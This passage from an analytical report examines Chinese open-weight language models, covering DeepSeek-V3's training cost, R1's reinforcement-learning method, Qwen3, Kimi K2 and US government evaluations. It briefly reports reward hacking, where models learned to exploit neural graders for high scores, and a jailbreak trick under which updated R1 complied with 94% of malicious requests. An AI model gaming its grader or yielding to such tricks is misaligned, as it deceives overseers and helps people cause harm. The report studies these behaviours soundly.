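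"Built on Llama" could mean using either its design or its weights, though. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) also write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that many Chinese labs initially built on Llama, and they link to two examples. One is Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca, a project that did take Llama's weights and train them further on Chinese text, and the other is Yi.

The release helped people who could not pretrain a model, and it gave better-funded labs a tested design to copy. But Chinese developers needed Llama's weights to get a base model that good for only a short time. Z.ai released a small bilingual model with its own design in March 2023, only weeks after the first Llama. In November, 01.AI's Yi-34B led Hugging Face's ranking of open base models, ahead of the largest Llama 2, which was less than four months old. The weights therefore gave Chinese developers a head start of somewhere between four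 and nine months, depending on whether one counts from Llama 2 or the first Llama. It might have been a little longer if 01.AI had also had to work out its own design.

### Chinese weights in American products

Over the next two years the direction reversed. Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and 63% of new adaptations that month had a Chinese base model. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, the most of any family. These numbers show which weights developers choose, but they exaggerate the amount of original work because they include compressed copies and merged models as well as models that somebody has trained further.

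American companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customer-service chatbots on Qwen, according to Luong, who also cites one investor's rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese base models. That figure is probably too high for start-ups in general. A firmer example is Harvey, a legal-AI company in San Francisco that built its first in-house model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) reported this in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Harvey's own account. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs.

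These companies can buy access to better American models. They choose Chinese ones because the Chinese models are cheap and good enough, and because a company with the weights can train the model on its own data. Harvey also avoided pretraining a model of K3's size, which few companies of its kind could afford. Open weights are therefore worth a lot to a business that cannot train a large model itself, even when it could buy access to a stronger closed model.

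American officials now have a worry similar to the one the Beijing Academy raised with Li Qiang. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security, working with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported on an investigation that included questions to Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the programming tool Cursor. The committee found that American companies use Chinese weights widely, that much of this use is hard to trace, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance. It also warned that Chinese developers have begun to tighten their licenses, requiring some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

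Meta had presented its own openness as a way to prevent this. Fortune (2024) reported the argument of Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, that the world would settle on an open standard for AI and that it would be China's if the United States dropped the ball. But Llama lost its position while anyone could still download it. Developers moved to Qwen because it had become better and came in many sizes. By December 2025, 22 Chinese releases stood above the best American open-weight model in a ranking by users' votes that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce. (They caution that developers can game such rankings.)

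### When released weights add little

Another openly released model should add little to a country's capabilities once it has base models that are just as good. Chinese developers' use of Llama fits this. They used it heavily in 2023, and DeepSeek built two of its six small models on it in January 2025, but they had little reason to use it once Qwen and DeepSeek were ahead. Licensing may partly explain why DeepSeek chose Llama for those two models, since Alibaba restricted the use of its largest Qwen 2.5 model, the one closest in size to the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

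How far this applies to other American weights depends on how good the models are. Llama was never clearly the best American model. Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4 when Meta released it. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, came closest, and Meta said it rivaled the best closed models, but OpenAI and Anthropic had models at least as good. Chinese companies could therefore train an equivalent of each Llama within months, so the weights were of low value to them. The weights of a model well ahead of anything in China would be more valuable, because besides saving a Chinese lab money, they would give it capabilities that it could not match with its own models for some months.

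## DeepSeek-V3 and the disputed $5.6 million training cost

DeepSeek released V3 at the end of December 2024. It had pretrained the model itself, without starting from the weights of Llama or any other model, and published a long, unusually detailed account of the process. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading American models. DeepSeek put its training cost at $5.576 million.

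Few people outside the field noticed the $5.6 million figure until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. Investors then took the figure as a sign that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. The figure also matters because, if $5.6 million is enough to match a leading American model, nearly every government can afford to do so.

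### How DeepSeek arrived at the figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the training cost from GPU-hours. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, extending the maximum text length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 2,788,000 GPU-hours comes to $5.576 million.

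The $5.6 million figure is an estimate of what the training would have cost on rented chips. DeepSeek didn't pay this sum, because it used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. DeepSeek reported the number of GPU-hours and openly stated the rental price it assumed to convert them to dollars. At $1.50 per GPU-hour the total would be $4.2 million, and at $3 it would be $8.4 million.

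DeepSeek also said that the $5.6 million figure excluded the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data." (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see how much that part contributes.) Many news reports dropped this qualification.

### Checking the hours against the chips

The rule of thumb used earlier for Yi also works for V3 if we count only the 37 billion parameters it uses for each token, out of 671 billion in total. Six operations × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

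The 2,664,000 GPU-hours of pretraining are 9.6 billion chip-seconds. To finish training in that time, each chip had to perform about 340 trillion useful operations per second. An H800 can perform at most 990 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion on the 8-bit numbers that V3 mostly used, so DeepSeek needed 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Well-run training on 16-bit numbers often reaches 35–45%, so the claimed GPU-hours do not require unusual efficiency.

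*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which matches the original figure. The paper puts the speed of each chip at 385 to 432 trillion operations per second, higher than 340 trillion because it also counts the arithmetic the model uses to compare tokens with one another. Since both papers come from DeepSeek, this shows only that the company's numbers agree with each other.

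An outside check by Epoch AI also found the reported figures plausible. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs, and considered the chip hours, if anything, high for a model of this design. It calculated that the chips ran at 23% of their 8-bit peak, assuming that DeepSeek had the version of the H800 that plugs into an ordinary server slot. Lenovo Press lists that card's 8-bit peak as 3,026 trillion operations per second, which must be halved for ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek has the faster version, whose higher peak lowers the percentage to the 17% given above.

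None of these calculations proves that DeepSeek used only 14.8 trillion tokens. Anyone can check the model's size from the published weights, but not the amount of text used to train it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, makes this point in a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, though he takes the $6 million at face value. If DeepSeek had secretly trained on twice as much text, the run would have taken twice as long, and outsiders would have had trouble telling.

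Some people suspected that DeepSeek had used more computing than it reported, because V3 seemed too good for so little. Meta used about twice as much on its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and got a clearly weaker model. Epoch AI attributes the difference mainly to better design, and later releases support that explanation. Epoch AI lists three models from the second half of 2025, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at between 4.2 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is not much more than V3. OpenAI had no reason to make DeepSeek's claim look plausible.

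### Where the savings came from

The largest saving came from the mixture of experts. In a dense model, every parameter helps process every token. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the biggest block of parameters with 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that every token uses. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The model can therefore store a lot of knowledge in its 671 billion parameters while doing only as much arithmetic as a model about one-eighteenth the size. Zhao and colleagues put training at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3.1, a dense model.

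If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others get little training, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus. The router picks the eight experts with the highest sum of score and bonus, then combines their outputs using the scores alone. After each training step, the software lowers each overloaded expert's bonus by 0.001 and raises each underloaded expert's bonus by the same amount.

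DeepSeek's compressed attention memory saves money mainly after training, so it explains little of the $5.6 million training cost. As a model generates text, it stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, to avoid recalculating them. In each layer of V3, these would take 32,768 numbers per token. DeepSeek trained the model to compress them into 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct what it needs, and to store another 64 that record the token's position. Across 61 layers, at two bytes per number, that is about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 kilobytes for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then takes up 7 gigabytes of chip memory instead of 52, which lets DeepSeek serve more users per chip.

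The third saving was 8-bit arithmetic, which in theory runs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on the same chip but rounds numbers more coarsely. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so software has to scale each batch of numbers to fit, and one very large number can push the rest so close to zero that they lose their detail. DeepSeek limited this loss by scaling every group of 128 numbers separately (for the weights, every block of 128 by 128). It also found that the H800 adds up 8-bit products with too little precision, causing errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so it regularly moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

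DeepSeek also had to keep its chips from sitting idle while they exchanged data. Each layer's experts were spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so nearly every token had to travel between chips in every layer. DeepSeek found that this traffic took about as long as the arithmetic, so doing one after the other would have nearly doubled the length of the run. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds small batches into the chain of chips from both ends, so that a chip can calculate for one batch while it exchanges data for another. The router can send each token to at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once per server, and the chips inside the server pass it on over their faster links. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic, which left fewer for arithmetic.

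These savings don't simply multiply. The mixture of experts cut the arithmetic by a factor of ten compared with the largest Llama, but it also created most of the traffic, which used up much of what 8-bit arithmetic should have gained. The chips ended up working at about the speed of a good 16-bit run. Some of the techniques were also not new. DeepSeek had already used the compressed attention memory and its version of the experts in V2. *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), reports that leading American labs were already training with 8-bit numbers.

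### What the $5.6 million leaves out

Most of DeepSeek's critics did not dispute the GPU-hours. They objected to comparing the cost of one final run with everything American companies spend. Patel and colleagues likened it to taking one item from a product's bill of materials and presenting it as the price of the whole. Gregory Allen, in *Written Testimony*, to a House committee, said that the figure omitted hundreds of earlier experiments. (He also said it omitted post-training, which is true of the reasoning training for R1 but not of V3's own post-training. That is in the total, at $10,000.)

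DeepSeek's papers allow a rough estimate of what one such experiment cost. To test 8-bit training, the company trained a model about the size of V2 on roughly a trillion tokens, once with 8-bit and once with 16-bit numbers. Zhao and colleagues put V2's training computation at 155 billion operations per token, so at V3's speed each run would have taken about 110,000 GPU-hours. The pair would have cost around $450,000, or 8% of the $5.6 million reported for V3. Most experiments are much smaller, but a dozen pairs this size would have cost nearly as much as that reported total.

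The $5.6 million also excludes salaries. Patel and colleagues count about 150 employees and mention offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. Even at an illustrative average of $200,000, the payroll would be $30 million a year. The total also leaves out the cost of building an early R1-series model, which DeepSeek used to write some of V3's post-training examples.

Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. They estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million, but they don't show the documents behind these numbers. The two companies also used the chips for trading and for serving customers, so the estimate is a guide to the resources behind V3 rather than a measure of its cost.

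American figures often have the opposite problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training its foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. If he meant GPT-4, it cost at least 18 times DeepSeek's figure for V3 but took only about six times as much computation. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, training GPT-4 would have cost about $34 million. The rest of the difference must come from slower or more expensive chips and whatever else Altman included.

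### The claim about 50,000 forbidden chips

A more serious accusation was that DeepSeek had hidden its real hardware. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, "which they can't talk about, obviously," because of the export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview, according to Fortune (2025). Neither offered evidence.

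Wang and SemiAnalysis both give a figure of 50,000 chips, but Wang described them all as H100s. Patel and colleagues reject that description. They believe DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, and that the rest of the 50,000 were H20s it had received or ordered. Amodei had also spoken of 50,000 H100s in interviews but corrected himself in his essay.

Of these chips, only the H100s could not have been legally shipped to China. Amodei thought it very likely that DeepSeek's H100s, if it had any, were smuggled, although Chinese companies could also rent such chips abroad. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. When DeepSeek published more about R1 in September 2025, it disclosed that it also owned A100s and had used them for early experiments with smaller models. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia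 confirmed the H800s used for R1 had arrived before the restrictions on them took effect. These statements do not establish whether DeepSeek also had H100s.

The accusation matters for judging the export controls but has little bearing on the $5.6 million. An H100 does the same amount of arithmetic per second as an H800, so a secret run on H100s would have taken a similar number of GPU-hours, or somewhat fewer because the H100's links are faster. Owning 48,000 other chips would not have added GPU-hours to this run. Hidden chips would mean that DeepSeek could run more experiments than it acknowledged, but the $5.6 million never included the cost of experiments.

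### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's number and argued that it was unremarkable. He published his essay in the week of the stock-market fall, mainly to defend the chip controls. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, as developers find better methods and ways to use their hardware. Nine to 12 months earlier, Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's," so an equally good model should by then have cost three or four times less. Amodei allowed another factor of two because V3 was not as good as Sonnet. He concluded that, on the normal trend, a model like V3 should have cost about eight times less than the American models of a year before.

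The numbers roughly fit, since eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, or a few tens of millions. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it labels speculative, is also eight times V3's. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older "for a good deal less cost," though the savings were nowhere near the ratios people had been quoting. In his view, the novelty was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected cost reduction.

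The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate. In 2020, Amodei's former team at OpenAI estimated a rate of only 1.68 times per year. At that rate, with the same factor of two for quality, costs would be expected to fall by a factor of about 3.4 over a year, and V3 would have cost less than half the expected amount. But the older figure excluded improvements in hardware and engineering, and Amodei thinks progress has sped up since. Patel and colleagues also cite estimates of about four times per year for better methods alone. The factor of two for quality is harder to check because it rests partly on Anthropic's internal tests. Still, Amodei seems right that V3 was a very good example of a familiar trend rather than a break with it.

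This interpretation was reassuring for Nvidia's shareholders, but it also makes V3 stronger evidence that other countries can replicate American models. If V3 resulted from a steady fall in costs rather than a stroke of genius, any competent team with a few thousand chips can expect to reach the same result after a wait.

Amodei answers that the leaders benefit from the same trend, and spend their savings on bigger models instead of cheaper ones. Musk's company xAI, for example, released Grok 3 in February 2025 after using about a hundred times as much computing as DeepSeek had used for V3. At V3's cost per operation, that much computing would cost more than $500 million. Yet Grok 3 had no clear lead over the March 2025 version of V3. It scored only about two points higher on the scale that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, which is within the margin of error.

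### The $294,000 figure for R1

DeepSeek released a second, smaller figure in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of its paper on R1. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. CTV News called this the first estimate the company had released for the model.

The number covers only the step from V3 to R1, which consisted mostly of reinforcement learning. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* rightly adds the roughly $6 million for the base model. The 80 hours on 512 H800s that news reports mentioned account for only $82,000 of the number, at $2 per GPU-hour. Most of the rest paid for training an experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, for 198 hours on the same number of chips, and about $10,000 went to preparing examples. V3 and R1 together cost just under $5.9 million, still excluding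 the earlier research.

In January 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a higher cost for this step, about $1 million, but warned that the result depended on a batch size that DeepSeek had not disclosed. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had kept silent about how much computing R1 took because the amount would reveal how many chips it really had. If the Nature figure is right, the training itself would not have revealed this, since it used a quarter as many chips as V3 did. The figure still rests on DeepSeek's word, because peer reviewers can check whether it is consistent with the method but can't inspect the company's records.

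### Which cost matters to a state

| What is counted | Approximate cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each |
| Buying the cluster that trained it | $40–65 million | 2,048 chips at $20,000–32,000 each |
| The whole company's computing | $2.5 billion | Patel and colleagues' estimates for servers and their operation |

The price range for the cluster is based on two estimates for all 50,000 chips, Amodei's $1 billion and Patel and colleagues' $1.6 billion for complete servers, each divided by 50,000 to get a price per chip. The range may be a little low because many of the 50,000 chips are the less powerful H20s.

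The first row is the cost of one more model for an organization that already has the chips, the staff and a working method. It is the right number for predicting how many groups inside China could train something like V3, and it explains why several soon did. A government that owned no suitable chips would have to start with the cost in the second row. That money would buy more than one model, though, since training V3 occupied the cluster for only 57 days.

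The third row is closest to what a state would need to keep up with the frontier year after year. It probably overstates the cost of repeating V3 itself, because DeepSeek already paid for the failed ideas and published the successful ones. But a follower still has to find its own engineers, and the next model will need experiments that nobody has published.

A major power could pay any of these sums. Even the largest, $2.5 billion, is about a fifth of the price of the newest American aircraft carrier. Chips are harder to get. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the company to just over 2,000.

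## DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 in 2025

DeepSeek-V3 matched American models of a kind that several companies already knew how to build, but DeepSeek's next model, R1, reproduced a new capability. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning and that the model performed better when given more time to reason. It did not publish the weights or the training method, and it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after the preview.

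DeepSeek was already working on reasoning in early 2024, when it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI's o1 then showed that reinforcement learning could improve this kind of reasoning much more than anyone had publicly demonstrated.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It started from V3's base model and at first skipped the usual step of training the model on examples of good answers. Human solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts behind them, and DeepSeek suspected that imitating such solutions would limit what the model tried. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and used software to grade the result.

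For a mathematics problem, the software compared the final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it ran the code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that used the markers correctly, but nothing rewarded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because software could not easily check them. It also avoided using a neural network to grade reasoning problems, since a model in long training tends to find and exploit such a grader's mistakes.

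The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and each answer receives a reward r. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Here A_i is the "advantage" of answer i and std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the reward for markers. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write the correct answers and less likely to write the wrong ones. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model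 solves only some of the time.

More exactly, training adjusts the weights to increase the average, over the group, of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL

where ρ_i is the probability that the current model would write answer i, divided by the probability when it actually wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ_i within a set range, so that a few lucky answers cannot change the model too much at once. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek gave this penalty a very small weight (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

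The more common algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing. When DeepSeek compared the two on a small model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO's main advantage was therefore the savings, which mattered to a company short of chips.

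V3's base model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students. After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million graded answers, the resulting model, which DeepSeek called R1-Zero, solved 77.9%. When R1-Zero attempted each problem 16 times and software took the most common answer, the figure rose to 86.7%.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait," "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of checking one's work, but checking led to correct answers more often, and so to more reward. Guo and colleagues describe a sudden rise in the word "wait" as an "aha moment." But the big spikes came after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, which may explain part of the change. The base model's training data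 also included a lot of worked reasoning from the web, so reinforcement learning probably strengthened existing behavior rather than creating it.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model handled ordinary requests poorly. DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained it in four stages.

DeepSeek began by fine-tuning the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero wrote the original solutions, software discarded the wrong ones, and human annotators and V3 rewrote the rest in a conversational style. The model became better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics, and its AIME score fell to 59.0%. A round of reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language, raised the score to 74.0%.

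DeepSeek then had this improved model solve a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on both sets. The last stage was 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded answers for being helpful and harmless. Neural networks had to score those qualities, and DeepSeek had found that using such scores for too long taught the model to get high scores without giving better answers. It therefore used them only in the final 400 steps.

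The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only two points more than R1-Zero, so nearly all of its skill at contest mathematics had come from the first, simple procedure. The later stages made R1 readable and generally useful. They also improved its programming, and its rating on problems from the programming site Codeforces was 2,029, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero.

This procedure needs a strong base model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on the AIME when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, and 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on R1's solutions instead. A lab with a weaker base model would therefore have struggled to repeat R1's training, but it could train its model on R1's solutions once DeepSeek had released R1's weights.

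### R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using o1 from mainland China. R1 and o1 were about equal on most tests of mathematics and programming. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1, and 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in software projects, compared with 48.9% for o1. R1 was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and on Aider, a test of editing code (53.3% to 61.7%). It was far behind on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts (30.1% to 47.0%).

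DeepSeek chose these tests itself, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their filters may have missed reworded versions of older test questions in the training data. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after R1's release. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems and o1 solved 12.0, so R1 could solve new math problems nearly as well as o1.

Results are similar on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's benchmark scale. It puts o1-preview at 135, R1 at 139 and the full version of o1, released in December 2024, at 142. DeepSeek thus passed the preview in four months. Its May 2025 update of R1 scored just under 142, matching the full o1 within the margin of error less than six months after o1's release. Some American companies and officials say DeepSeek achieved this partly by training on American models' outputs.

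### What Alibaba and Moonshot built

Alibaba and Moonshot had also started developing reasoning models before DeepSeek published how it trained R1. Alibaba released a preview of its model, QwQ, in November 2024, and Moonshot announced Kimi K1.5 in the same week as R1. QwQ was clearly weaker than R1, scoring 50.0% on the 2024 AIME in DeepSeek's comparison.

Alibaba released its main model of 2025, Qwen3, in April, and Moonshot released its own, Kimi K2, in July. Both were mixture-of-experts models with open weights, but their designs differed.

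| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 (largest version) | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 235 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 22 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens | 36 trillion tokens | 15.5 trillion tokens |
| Training compute, by the six-operations rule | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
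| Experts per layer | 256, plus one shared | 128 | 384, plus one shared |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Compressed attention memory | Yes | No | Yes |

Alibaba trained a smaller model on much more text. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it collected twice as many tokens as it had for the previous generation, in 119 languages. Its older models produced trillions of these tokens. One model extracted text from PDFs and another cleaned it up, while models specialized in mathematics and programming wrote textbooks, exercises and code. Alibaba trained the new model first on about 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and finally on a few hundred billion from long documents. In Alibaba's tests, the base model beat V3's on 14 of 15 benchmarks with about a third as many parameters.

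Qwen3's most visible new feature was a single model that could either reason at length or answer immediately, and users could limit how long it reasoned. In July Alibaba went back to separate models for the two purposes. The reasoning model scored 145 on the ECI, six points more than the combined model had in April. Epoch AI lists the same size and training compute for both, so better post-training presumably accounts for most of the gain.

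Alibaba borrowed selectively from DeepSeek. It took the idea of dividing a model into many small experts from a 2024 DeepSeek paper, but left out the shared expert and used Google's form of memory-saving attention instead of DeepSeek's. Its post-training followed nearly the same steps as R1's: examples of long reasoning, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, fine-tuning on a mix of reasoning and ordinary answers, then reinforcement learning on general tasks. Alibaba also used GRPO.

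Moonshot stayed much closer to V3. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that both models have 61 layers of the same width and use DeepSeek's compressed attention memory. Moonshot raised the number of experts to 384 because its small-scale experiments showed that the model would then reach the same quality with about 13% less computation. It also cut the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens with one another, from 128 to 64. Keeping all 128 would have reduced the model's prediction error by only about 1%, while adding 83% to the computation needed to run it on very long texts. Long texts mattered because Moonshot wanted K2 to work as an agent, and agents accumulate them as they use tools over many steps.

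Like DeepSeek, Moonshot trained on H800s, but it rejected two techniques DeepSeek had used to speed up training. It decided that the DualPipe schedule needed too much memory for a trillion-parameter model, and it avoided 8-bit arithmetic because early trials suggested it might reduce quality.

### Kimi K2's new optimizer

Moonshot's main technical contribution was a new optimizer, the procedure that turns a model's errors into corrections to its weights. The new optimizer built on Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and others had published in late 2024. Models trained with Muon learn more from each token of text than those trained with the usual optimizer, AdamW, but Moonshot found that Muon became unstable in large models. The instability appeared in the attention heads, which score how relevant one token is to another by multiplying a "query" from one by a "key" from the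 other. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, these scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that often makes training fail.

The standard remedy, rescaling the queries and keys directly, doesn't work with DeepSeek's compressed attention because the finished model never writes out the full keys. Moonshot's QK-Clip method instead rescales the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each training step, it does this for any head whose highest score exceeds 100. If a head has reached 400, the method halves both its query weights and its key weights, which brings the score back to 100. A part of the keys that all heads share needs separate treatment. K2's scores rose to the limit early in training and later fell below it on their own, and Moonshot trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error.

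Moonshot combined an American optimizer with a Chinese architecture, solved a problem the combination caused, and published the solution. A South Korean developer was using it by August 2026. However, *Motif 3* (2026) reports that in early experiments it shrank some of the key weights almost to zero, so a lab that adopts a published method may still have to repair it.

Moonshot also put great effort into training data for agents. It gathered more than 3,000 real software tools, had models invent over 20,000 more, and created thousands of simulated agents and gave them tasks. Other models acted as the users and tools, and a judge model kept only the attempts that met written criteria. For programming, K2 worked in real environments where tests either passed or failed. This extended R1's use of checkable rewards to software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning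 because the tasks take a long time to grade.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, examined DeepSeek's models in September 2025. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers R1, R1's May update and V3.1, which was released in August. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including private ones that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. Thirteen benchmarks measured performance, and the rest covered areas such as security and censorship.

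The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also matched V3.1's performance at 35% lower cost on average. When testers used a common trick for evading refusals, the updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's own tests of the original R1 had found a similar weakness: with such tricks, 86% of its answers were unsafe when it ran without the filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters.

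Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, on November 6, 2025, and CAISI tested it the same month. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives scores for several generations of models, in percent of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | R1 (Jan. 2025) | R1 update (May) | V3.1 (Aug.) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov.) | Opus 4 (May) | GPT-5 (Aug.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
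| Cybench (security exercises) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. "Modest" is fair for software engineering, but the gain on CVE-Bench was 14 points. On science and mathematics, Kimi K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 and came close to GPT-5 or slightly passed it. It remained well behind both models at fixing bugs and exploiting software flaws, tasks that take many steps and have a more direct security use.

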